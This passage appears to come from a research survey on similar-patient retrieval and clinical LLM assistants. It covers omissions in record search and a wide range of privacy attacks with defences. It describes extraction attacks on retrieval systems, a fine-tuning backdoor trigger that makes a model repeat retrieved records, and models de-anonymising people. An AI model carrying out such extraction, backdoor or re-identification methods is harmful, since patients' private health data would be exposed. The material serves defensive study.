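The tests so far scored search engines and language models, but in a clinic a doctor decides what to do with the results. Similar cases could improve that decision, waste the doctor's time or suggest a wrong diagnosis. Researchers need a controlled study to measure these effects, with doctors assessing comparable patients with and without access to similar cases.

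A search of research preprints found no such study using written patient summaries or hospital records, though a medical journal may have published one. The closest work, *CarePre* (2018), reports interviews with three medical experts about a system that shows similar patients from hospital records next to a prediction. All three found the similar patients useful, although the display took time to learn. One said that the comparison gave "more confidence of the prediction results". More confidence helps only if the prediction is right, and interviews can't establish whether it is.

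### Doctors shown similar pictures

Controlled studies do exist for medical images. In 2019 and 2020, 302 people from 41 countries took part in an online experiment run from the Medical University of Vienna. Most were dermatologists or training to be. They diagnosed close-up photographs of pigmented skin spots by choosing among seven possible diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

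| Help | What the screen showed | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | A percentage for each condition | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Model's cancer risk | One percentage | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar pictures | The four closest pictures for each condition | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Other people's answers | The share of earlier participants who chose each condition | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

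The same neural network calculated the probabilities and picked the similar pictures, so the difference came from how the screen presented its output. The similar-picture screen always showed four pictures for each of the seven conditions, 28 in total, so it didn't directly show which condition the network had rated as likely. Participants had to judge the resemblance themselves, and they enlarged fewer of the pictures as the experiment went on.

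The researchers also tested the effect of misleading probabilities in a second experiment with 155 participants. Using the network's probabilities correctly raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points. When the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell by 6.3 points, and even experts did worse than they had alone. Nobody tested misleading similar pictures, but showing a retrieved patient with a confirmed but irrelevant diagnosis could plausibly do the same harm.

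Similar images did help in a study of chest CT scans. In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), eight readers saw the three most similar scans along with their diagnoses, and their accuracy on 80 patients rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. The result may differ from that of the skin screen because this tool showed only the closest matches, so three scans with the same diagnosis amounted to a recommendation. But the readers saw the same 80 patients twice, two weeks apart and always with the tool the second time, and no control group read them twice without it. All the patients also had one of only four diseases, which makes the task easier than ordinary practice.

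*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic test with 108 scans and 22 possible diagnoses. Eight radiologists each read 27 scans without the tool and 27 different ones with it. The radiologist drew a box around a suspicious area, and the tool searched 6,542 scans for similar patterns. It also listed diseases that could cause the pattern and linked to articles about them, so any benefit might not come from the similar cases.

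Röhrich and colleagues report that reading time fell by 31.3% after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average fell by 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds. Some of the reduction may be due to experience, because the readings with the tool took place 9 to 15 months after those without it. The paper also reports a trend towards higher "overall" accuracy, from 34.7% to 42.2%, but those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

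| Correct diagnoses | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 33 of 95 (34.7%) | 65 of 154 (42.2%) |
| Radiologist did not | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) |
| All readings | 97 of 216 (44.9%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Accuracy rose by 7.5 and 5.4 points in the two groups but by only 1.8 points overall. Accuracy can rise in both groups without any radiologist getting better. Before they had the tool, radiologists probably looked things up mainly for the hardest scans. With it, they also looked things up for scans of medium difficulty. Moving those scans from the group without lookups to the group with them raises the average of both, because they are harder than the easy scans and easier than the hardest ones. The study is reasonable evidence that the tool saves time, but not that it improves diagnosis.

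Even the time saved may depend on which tasks researchers time. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, a smaller study with three readers and 28 patients, time spent reading a scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds when readers had to use a search tool. Time spent on research rose from 31 to 81 seconds, so the total was 135 seconds either way. Accuracy was 53.6% with the tool and 35.7% without it, a difference the study describes only as a trend.

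These results suggest that a tool for written cases should show why each case matched and which diagnosis the matches support, and that its designers should test it with doctors as well as measure its search scores. Other findings may not apply to text. A radiologist can compare two scans at a glance, but ten summaries of average length from PMC-Patients contain 4,100 words, which take over 16 minutes to read. But unlike a list of probabilities, a written case describes treatments and outcomes. The image studies tested only diagnosis, so they can't show whether similar cases help doctors choose a treatment.

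### Omissions leave nothing to check

Since few doctors have 16 minutes to spare, a language model will usually condense the material for them, and it may leave out something important. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that such omissions will become a bigger obstacle than invented statements. The paper is about searches of the patient's own record, which is often too long for a model to read in full, so a search engine first selects the passages that seem relevant.

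When the program links a statement to the note it supposedly came from, doctors can check whether it was invented, though Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't follow such links. Links don't help with omissions, because there is no statement to check. An omission may happen because the search missed a passage or because the model ignored one it received, and the answer looks the same in both cases. To be sure nothing was left out, doctors would have to read the whole record, which the tool was supposed to spare them.

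Measuring omissions is difficult for the same reason. If reviewers know of ten relevant notes in a record and a search finds eight, its measured recall is 80%. But if the record contains two more relevant notes that both the search and the reviewers missed, the true recall is 8 out of 12, or 67%. On a large record, the measured recall is therefore usually an upper limit on the true recall.

In an ongoing interview study, Roberts has asked eight clinicians about their concerns. All eight brought up invented statements. None had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer raised them, and then all agreed that they were a significant concern. Eight people are too few to represent the profession, and agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion is weak evidence of a strong opinion. Roberts and colleagues say they know of no large study of the harm omissions cause. They show that omissions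 are hard to detect, but not how common or dangerous they are.

They also predict that language models will improve faster than search, so invented details will become rarer while omissions persist. One of their examples is a 2020 competition to search research on COVID-19. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round, but by the third, competitors had data for tuning their systems, and modern methods were clearly ahead. This suggests that search can also improve quickly when developers have good test data, which hospitals mostly lack for their own records.

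### A missed allergy

An invented example shows how an omission can change a prescription. A 64-year-old man has mild pneumonia, and his doctor asks an assistant which antibiotic to give. His record contains 400 documents going back to 2006. A 2013 letter from another hospital describes a swollen throat and wheezing after a dose of amoxicillin, but nobody added this to his allergy list. The assistant searches for "antibiotic treatment for pneumonia" and reads the top 20 documents. The letter does not mention pneumonia and ranks 35th, so the assistant does not read it.

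| Fact the answer needs | Source | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on the X-ray | Yesterday's scan report | Yes |
| Mild illness, able to swallow tablets | Today's note | Yes |
| Normal kidney function | Last week's blood test | Yes |
| No drugs that would interact | Medication list | Yes |
| Severe reaction to amoxicillin | Letter from 2013 | No |

The assistant recommends amoxicillin, a common choice for mild pneumonia, and links each of the four facts to its source. The doctor opens all four links, finds no mistakes and prescribes amoxicillin. If the doctor had seen the letter, they would have chosen a drug from another family, such as doxycycline. A careful doctor would also ask about allergies, but the patient might be confused or have forgotten.

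Roberts and colleagues recommend judging answers against lists of required facts, or *nuggets*, much as Kim and colleagues did in their tests of medical retrieval. In the pneumonia example, every statement is correct, so a check for invented claims would find no errors, but the answer contains only four of the five required facts and so scores 80%. An answer that omitted only the kidney result would get the same score, even though that omission would not change the prescription. The lists should therefore mark the facts that would change the decision.

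*ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) is a public test of this kind. It pairs questions that patients posted online with excerpts from the MIMIC hospital notes. Annotators labelled every sentence of an excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the question. An excerpt has 25.7 sentences on average, of which 6.6 are essential. The main score for factual accuracy compares the sentences an answer cites with the essential ones. If an answer cites four of six essential sentences and one non-essential sentence, its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/6 and its F1 score is 0.73.

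The excerpts average only 381 words, however, so the test shows whether a system recognises important sentences already in front of it, not whether it would find a letter among 400 documents. Building such lists for full records would take a great deal of expert reading, and Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible for every hospital to fully evaluate each new tool. They suggest dividing the work between people and language models. People are still needed because a model that could reliably recognise every missing fact could have put those facts in the answer.

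### Reading the whole record

If the search is the weak point, one solution is to give the model the entire record. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested this on 183 people screened or treated for breast cancer in one Finnish region. A cancer specialist prepared 1,664 questions and answers on topics such as tumour type and treatment. Fourteen language models, all running on local computers, read each patient's full record.

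The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for a simple text-matching rule. An automatic grader marked 78 of the model's answers as wrong. A specialist reviewed these and found clinically significant errors in 48 and minor errors in 15. The other 15 were correct. The significant errors amount to 2.9% of all answers, or about one for every four patients. Questions about the order of events were harder than those about facts stated in a single report. When the models were asked whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, their accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%.

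The test was easier than reading a real record. The authority that supplied the data had already removed everything unrelated to breast cancer, which did much of the selection that a search engine would do. The longest file had 5,508 words, less than the combined length of four typical discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The prompts listed the possible answers, and the team dropped questions that the specialist answered differently on a second reading two months later. Nobody ran the same models with a search step, so the results don't show that reading everything works better.

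Accuracy also fell slightly as the files got longer, from 96.4% for the shortest quarter to 93.8% for the longest. However, the longer files belonged to different patients and may have been harder for other reasons. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Longer inputs solve part of the problem. If the whole record fits in the input, the search can't miss the letter from 2013, but the model can still fail to use it. Records are also growing as hospitals exchange more data. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) uses records that often span decades and contain thousands of events, too many for its models to process at once. Its system searches repeatedly. After each search, the model assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, identifies one missing aspect to search for next. This could find the allergy, but only if one of its queries covers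 allergies. A fixed checklist would be safer for facts that matter in almost every prescription.

The system's treatment of time could even work against the letter. Cao and colleagues assume that the beginning of a record and its most recent part matter most, so they combine each passage's similarity to the query with

time score = the larger of exp(−years before today / a) and exp(−years since the record began / b)

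If a and b are both two years, a note from last year scores 0.61. The letter, written 13 years ago and seven years after the man's record began, scores 0.03. The assumption makes sense for predicting the course of a disease, which the system was built to do, but an allergy noted in the middle of a record matters just as much.

Reading every patient summary also cannot replace searching for similar patients. The summaries in the second version of PMC-Patients would come to about 100 million words, so a system has to select from them. A doctor who sees five similar patients cannot know whether the search missed a sixth with the right diagnosis.

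### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have begun to use assistants that search a patient's record, though their reports say little about what the assistants miss or about patients' health. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a teaching hospital in Brussels. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. Eighteen used it daily and five stopped using it early. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week. The most common request was for a specific piece of information (37%), followed by summaries (27%) and help with writing notes (21%).

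Griot and colleagues wanted to find out whether staff would adopt the tool, so they did not measure patients' outcomes or time saved. Regular use by hundreds of busy people suggests that the tool is convenient, but it doesn't show that the answers are complete, since a doctor who trusts an incomplete summary will keep using the tool.

The assistant always gives the model the patient's active allergies, long-term conditions, medications and vaccinations from the structured part of the record. This prevents many dangerous omissions, but would not have helped the man with pneumonia, whose allergy appeared only in a letter. For each question, the assistant reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It reads only the ten most recent documents from other institutions, so it could easily miss an old letter from elsewhere.

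Users could rate each answer and give a reason. In the pilot they rated 47 answers, 22 of them negatively. They gave reasons for 16 of the negative ratings, reporting an omission in six cases and an invented statement in only one. The "invented" statement, that doctors were considering palliative care, turned out to be true but wasn't in the notes. One doctor noticed that the assistant seemed to have scan reports but no pathology reports. Doctors can report an omission only if they know what should be there, so the ratings probably understate the number of omissions. In routine use, staff rated fewer than 1% of answers, and Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't rely on such ratings to monitor safety.

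The publisher Elsevier is testing a version of its ClinicalKey AI assistant that searches both the patient's record and published research. According to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026), about 56 clinicians at four sites had submitted more than 1,500 evaluations by November 2026, and almost 98% rated the tool highly for usefulness. The average was about 27 evaluations per person, so a few enthusiasts could have contributed many of them. The figures don't measure whether clinicians acted on the answers, whether patients did better or how often the tool missed something. At Saint-Luc, only about half of the ratings were positive. The gap may be due as much to how the two projects collected ratings as to the tools themselves.

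### A trial that would measure patient outcomes

A cheap first step would be to test doctors on written cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised study that did this and compared clinicians' choices with experts' ratings of the options. It tested AI advice rather than similar cases, but the same design would show whether retrieved cases change decisions and whether misleading ones make those decisions worse, though not what happens to real patients.

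Hospitals could randomly assign doctors to one of two versions of the same assistant, one that retrieves similar patients and one that doesn't. Any difference would then come from the retrieved cases rather than from the language model. Assigning doctors is better than assigning patients, because a doctor who learns something from a retrieved case may also use it on a patient assigned to the version without retrieval.

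The trial could enroll patients who are still undiagnosed after the first round of tests. The main outcome could be a correct diagnosis within 90 days, judged later by specialists who don't know which version the doctor used. The trial should also count unnecessary invasive tests, harmful treatments and deaths. The analysis should include every patient, even those whose doctors ignored the tool, since the tool can't help patients if their doctors don't use it.

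For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the number of patients needed per group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. If the cases raised correct diagnoses from 40% to 50%, each group would need about 384 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, which makes them less informative. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number has to be multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The trial would then need about 1,500 patients and 75 doctors in total, which a few large hospitals could provide. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% would take about 13,000 patients in each group, so a first trial could realistically measure diagnosis but not survival.

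To measure omissions, reviewers who haven't seen the assistant's answers could read the full records of 200 randomly chosen patients and list the facts that should have affected each decision. Comparing these lists with the answers would show how often the assistant left out something important, and following the patients would show how often a doctor acted on an incomplete answer.

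## How patient information can leak

A trial with real patients would put their records into the system, where they can leak at several points. A hospital that adds patients to a similar-patient search stores their summaries, turns them into embeddings, may train a model on them, and shows some of them to doctors or a language model. Removing names reduces the risk at each point but doesn't make the summaries anonymous.

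### Recognising a patient without a name

Suppose a summary describes a patient in their forties who came to hospital in March 2024, in a region of two million people. The patient has a disease that affects one person in 20,000.

| Detail in the summary | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in the region | 2,000,000 |
| Has the disease | 100 |
| Is between 40 and 49 (about one person in eight) | 12 |
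| Went to hospital in March | 1 |

The last step assumes that each of the 12 went to hospital once that year. No single detail identifies the patient, but together they leave one candidate. To find the name, an attacker needs a second source with the same details, such as a local news story, a fundraising page or a conversation with a neighbour. The summary may then reveal things the attacker did not know, such as a psychiatric illness.

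A single match in a collection is weaker evidence of who a record belongs to than a single match in the population. Suppose a region has 12 patients in their forties with a given disease, and the collection contains one of them. Someone who knows only a neighbour's age and disease will find exactly one match, but the chance that it is the neighbour is only about 1 in 12.

Researchers have identified patients in hospital data that contained no names or addresses. They compared news reports about 81 named patients with discharge records from Washington State and matched 35 of the patients (43%) to a unique record (study cited in Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*).

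Shifting the dates, as the MIMIC team did, removes the risk shown in the last row of the table. Published case reports are harder to protect, because the authors' addresses usually reveal the patient's region and the publication date narrows down when the patient fell ill.

### Identifiers that software misses

Hospital notes also contain identifiers that an outsider would not recognise, such as a building's name or a clinic's abbreviation. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed 96% of them and missed 211, or about two per note. Stanford's TiDE program removed 76%, but the researchers withheld the list of each patient's known details that it normally receives, to make the comparison equal.

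Of Claude's 211 misses, 61 were local names and abbreviations. When the instructions described these categories, misses of this kind fell to 13, but the model also deleted more medical text by mistake. The share of its deletions that matched a marked identifier fell from 88% to 81%. Mistaken deletions make a similar-patient search worse if they remove a drug or a diagnosis.

Some of those apparent mistakes were correct removals. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them confirmed that all 49 were identifying. The number of identifiers in the notes is therefore unknown, and a program's measured success rate may be too high if it misses the same ones the annotators missed.

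A program that finds names in one hospital's notes can miss them in another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a neural network trained on one set of notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from elsewhere, while tools that look names up in dictionaries found 97%.

### Language models as detectives

Clinical notes can still contain clues to a patient's identity after every identifier on the standard US list has been removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that the list suits tables of data but ignores clues in prose that are correlated with identity. For example, a note that a patient hurt her back while conducting an orchestra contains no listed identifier, but few people in most cities would fit that description. Straight Arrow News reports in *HIPAA promised to keep your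 medical data secret* that the team found AI can restore identifying details to de-identified patient data.

Such clues may be uncommon in ordinary notes. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) looked for them in about 89,000 discharge summaries from three Scottish hospitals and describes them as rare and highly dependent on context. Their rarity and dependence on context also make them hard for a program to find.

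Language models that can search the web make it much easier to follow up these clues. Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *AgentDoxx*, using interviews about work instead of clinical notes. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. After removing direct identifiers, they asked language models to name each person. The five best set-ups succeeded for 47–48% of the interviews. Three models also named 15–28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training.

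For six of the set-ups with web search, 89–97% of the names the models gave with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could process thousands of texts and keep only the high-confidence answers.

These rates are probably far higher than they would be for most patients, because everyone in the test had a public web page and the interviews drew on those pages. Wen and Li could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 real anonymised interviews, although they had no list of true identities and may have missed others. The patients most at risk are those whose illness is already public, perhaps because a relative has written about it online.

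Wen and Li also tested a system-level instruction to respect privacy, which cut the models' success rate on a selected sample from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had still found it during its search. Diagnostic systems that search the web, such as DeepRare, carry a similar risk even when the doctor doesn't want to identify anyone. A detailed search query sends part of the patient's history to an outside company, and the results may include the patient's name.

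### What a model retains from training

Another risk of training on patient records is *memorisation*, where a model can reproduce specific details from its training data and not only general patterns. To test for this, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on notes from MIMIC-III and tried to recover patients' names together with their illnesses (*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, 2021). *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these simple attempts extracted nothing meaningful.

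Newer models, which write long texts instead of filling in missing words, have leaked much more. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale. They left the identifiers in to count how many the model would reproduce. Training raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. When given the beginnings of its training records, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

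The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use or a family bereavement. De-identifying the records before training would therefore have prevented many, but not all, of these leaks.

An attacker who already has more of a record can extract more. Li, Qian and colleagues measured how much of the output repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. This share was 2.3% when the model received the first 50 tokens of a record and 28.2% when it received the first 500, compared with 0% and 7.2% before training. In a related model, copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so stopping training when accuracy peaks is too late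 to prevent copying.

Few attackers would have the first page of a patient's record. Ronaghi and colleagues tested what attackers with less information could learn. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. The table shows how well these notes distinguished patients with a sensitive diagnosis from those without it, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing). The average covers six diagnoses, including depression and bipolar disorder.

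| What the attacker knows | HIV | Abortion | Average of six | Average advantage over patients not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family situation | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

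The last column separates memorisation from ordinary inference, since a model could guess a diagnosis from age and sex equally well for patients it had never seen. The advantage is large only when the attacker has the information in an appointment reminder, which a partner or billing clerk could easily see. With that information, 96% of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's real notes, and those notes drew on 2.8 different visits on average.

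Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have, so not every copied passage is a breach. The AUC counts only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which for HIV was about a third. The researchers had chosen patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and trained the model on their names and visit dates, which an attacker uses to call up the right record. The results are a warning against training on identifiable notes, but they do not measure the risk from a model trained on de-identified ones.

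Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, which can make memorisation worse because the same sensitive sentence appears many times in the training data. Deleting exact copies before training would solve only part of the problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one.

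### Telling memory from medical knowledge

Models such as Comet are trained on coded events instead of notes, and it is harder to tell whether they have memorised a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar model trained on MIMIC-IV. Given only a patient's age, the model predicted infectious disease, drug abuse or mental illness little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62. Given the first 50 codes of the record, its AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

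That rise may reflect good medical reasoning. In one case the model predicted HIV after a blood test showed very few of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In a more suspicious case, the model's input showed only that a 48-year-old had a history of falls and a short emergency visit, yet it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulated futures. Even that could be an inference, since heavy drinking often causes falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest slightly changing a personal detail, such as the age. If the prediction disappears, it may have come from one person's record.

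For a cleaner test of memorisation, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records in MIMIC-IV and trained a model on them. Such an artificial marker is called a *canary*. Nothing in a patient's history indicates which label they received, so a model can predict the label better than chance only by memorising it.

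After training, the AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, equivalent to chance, for others. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers overtrained another model on only 1,000 patients, and their labels could be recovered almost perfectly. The main model had memorised something about its patients as a group, but too little to reveal any one patient's label reliably.

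Their test with a real diagnosis found no leak. They chose patients who had depression, gave the model the shortest beginning of each record that matched only one training patient, and counted how often the model predicted depression. The rate was 16.4% for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it.

This is reassuring about small models trained on coded, de-identified records. But the model had only 50 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the largest version of Comet, and Li, Qian and colleagues found that larger language models memorise more. Patients with rare diseases may also be at greater risk than the average patient, because a single unusual code can single out their record.

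### Finding out who was in the training data

In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a person's record was used for training. If the model was trained on MIMIC, the attacker learns that the person was a patient at one Boston hospital. The attacker would learn a diagnosis if the training records came from an HIV clinic.

The usual attack relies on the fact that models tend to find familiar text less surprising. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

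loss = −(1/T) × sum of log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, calculated this for Llemr, a model that answers questions about records from MIMIC-IV. They used 10,000 questions and answers from its training data and 10,000 others. The average loss was 1.96 for the training examples and 2.22 for the rest.

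The two groups overlapped so much that the attack had an AUC of only 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside examples (100), it correctly flagged 1.46% of the training examples (146). If only one candidate in 100 had been in the training data, the same threshold would produce about 68 false flags for every correct one.

The attacker also needs a question and answer about the patient, and access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't show. The exact wording is less important, since the attack worked just as well when Nemecek and colleagues paraphrased the examples, with 1.59% correctly flagged. They tested single questions, but an attacker who combined many questions about one patient might get a stronger signal.

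Such attacks no longer require much expertise. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents written specifications for four security tests of clinical prediction models, including one for membership inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote the code and completed all 18 of their runs, at less than a dollar each. Hospitals can use such agents to check their own models, but attackers can use them too.

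### When the system repeats its records

A retrieval system can leak patient information even if the language model hasn't memorised any, because the system stores records word for word and passes some of them to the model with every question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one part of the question steers the search towards the records the attacker wants and the other gets the model to repeat them.

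Attackers who aren't looking for a particular patient can retrieve random records by entering random text. They can expose more of the collection with fewer questions by using each leaked record to write the next one. If each question exposed five random patients from a collection of 36,000, the size of MED-COPILOT's, an attacker would need about 16,600 questions to see 90% of the patients. A limit of 100 questions a day would extend the attack to more than five months, giving the hospital time to notice.

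Tran and colleagues also report an attack with a success rate of up to 94%. The attacker tampers with the language model during fine-tuning, adding a hidden trigger that makes it repeat retrieved documents. This requires much more access than typing questions, but a hospital that downloads a fine-tuned model from an unknown source could be exposed.

Membership inference also works on retrieval systems. The attacker takes a text that might be in the collection, blanks out some words and checks whether the system can restore them. Correct answers don't prove that the text is in the collection, because a good model can fill in many missing words from medical knowledge. One improved method therefore compares the answers with those of a reference system.

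A similar-patient search makes such tricks almost unnecessary, because its purpose is to show one patient's case to someone treating another. Suppose a hospital employee knows that a neighbour is 52 and has two uncommon illnesses. The employee enters these details as if they described a new patient. The top result is a record that matches all of them and also lists hepatitis C. The search has worked as intended, and the query looks like an ordinary clinical question in the log.

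*Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict in medical chatbots generally. Showing the retrieved evidence lets a doctor check an answer, but it also gives an attacker more information to exploit. A collection of published cases, such as PMC-Patients, is less of a risk because anyone can already read the articles. When a doctor searches such a collection, the query may be more sensitive than the results.

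### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker can work backwards from an embedding to the text it encodes, because an encoder places similar texts close together. This is called *embedding inversion*. Because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, a hospital might protect it less carefully than the notes.

The attacker needs the stored embedding and access to the same encoder, which for many systems is a free download. They write a guess, embed it and compare the result with the stored list. Take a stored embedding of (0.80, 0.60), with only two numbers for simplicity:

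| Guess | Its embedding | Inner product with the stored one |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a broken leg | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |
| A girl with kidney disease | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| A girl with kidney disease and hearing loss | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.998 |

Each improvement shows that the guess is getting closer to the original. In practice, the attacker trains a program to do this, using many texts whose embeddings they have calculated themselves. The trained program can then propose a text for a new embedding and correct that text step by step.

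An embedding can hold a lot of detail. A list of 768 numbers, a common length, takes up about 3,000 bytes in standard computer format, roughly as much as the text of an average PMC-Patients summary. The full text may not always be recoverable, and short passages should be easier to reconstruct than long ones. But an attacker who already knows most of a patient's story can infer a missing detail without recovering the text. For example, they can embed one version of the story with a positive HIV test and one with a negative test, and see which is closer to the stored embedding.

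Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a classifier to extract sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings of their MIMIC-IV model, and it performed about as well as chance (AUC of about 0.5). However, those embeddings represented the first 10 to 50 codes of a record, and the classifier had to infer a diagnosis from them. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could reconstruct the codes themselves, and it is weak evidence about encoders designed to preserve the meaning of a text.

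Hospitals should therefore encrypt embeddings, restrict access to them and delete them along with the original notes. Adding random noise to them would make inversion harder but would also disturb the ranking. Suppose the noise in each patient's score is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.02. Two patients whose true scores differ by 0.1 would almost never swap places, but two whose scores differ by 0.02 would do so 24% of the time. The ranking would change most in searches where many candidates have similar scores.

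### What protection costs

*Access control* limits who can search which records. It has to take effect before the search ranks patients, so that the language model never receives a record the user isn't allowed to see. It also has to cover every copy of a record. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. Restricting access leaves fewer patients to search. For a disease that affects one person in 20,000, a hospital with 400,000 patients can expect about 20 cases, while a network with 40 million can expect 2,000. Access control also doesn't stop employees who are allowed to search from looking up patients out of curiosity.

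*Local hosting* keeps records and questions on the hospital's own computers. This removes the risk of sending them to an outside company, and many data agreements require it. The strongest models are usually available only as online services, but how much a hospital loses by not using them depends on the task. Local models can be good enough for removing identifiers. Palacios and colleagues cite a test on 250 clinical letters in which local models removed about 99% of the identifying information. In their own test, however, GPT-oss-20B, which is small enough to run locally, cut its output short so often that it did worse than TiDE.

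*Group statistics* can replace individual cases, as in Epic's Best Care Choices. The doctor then can't see the details that would reveal a poor match, and small groups can still expose someone. A common precaution is to hide results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten, but combining two permitted results may still reveal information about one patient. If 8 of 30 patients had a complication, and 7 of the 29 who live outside a certain village did, then the one patient from the village had it. A minimum size also hides results for the patients for whom a similar-patient search is most useful. With a minimum of ten, a doctor whose patient has a disease shared by six others would see no results.

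*Synthetic substitutes* avoid showing a real person but lack real outcomes. If a model generates them from real records, it may also reproduce parts of those records. A less drastic option is changing identifying details in real cases. When Wen and Li replaced such details with plausible false ones, the models' success at naming people fell by half on average, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A false detail can also remove a clinical clue. For example, changing a shipyard worker's recorded occupation to teacher protects his identity but hides the likely source of his asbestos disease.

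### Differential privacy and rare patients

All of these methods leave some risk that is hard to quantify. *Differential privacy* instead sets a mathematical limit on what any result can reveal about one person. It requires a procedure that includes some randomness. Take two collections, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one patient. The procedure M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

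P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including a patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148, which is little protection.

Before publishing a count, an analyst can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. For ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 patients, regardless of the group's size. The table shows how this noise affects a 40% complication rate when the size of each group is already public.

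| Patients in the group | Patients with the complication | Typical error in the published rate |
|---|---|---|
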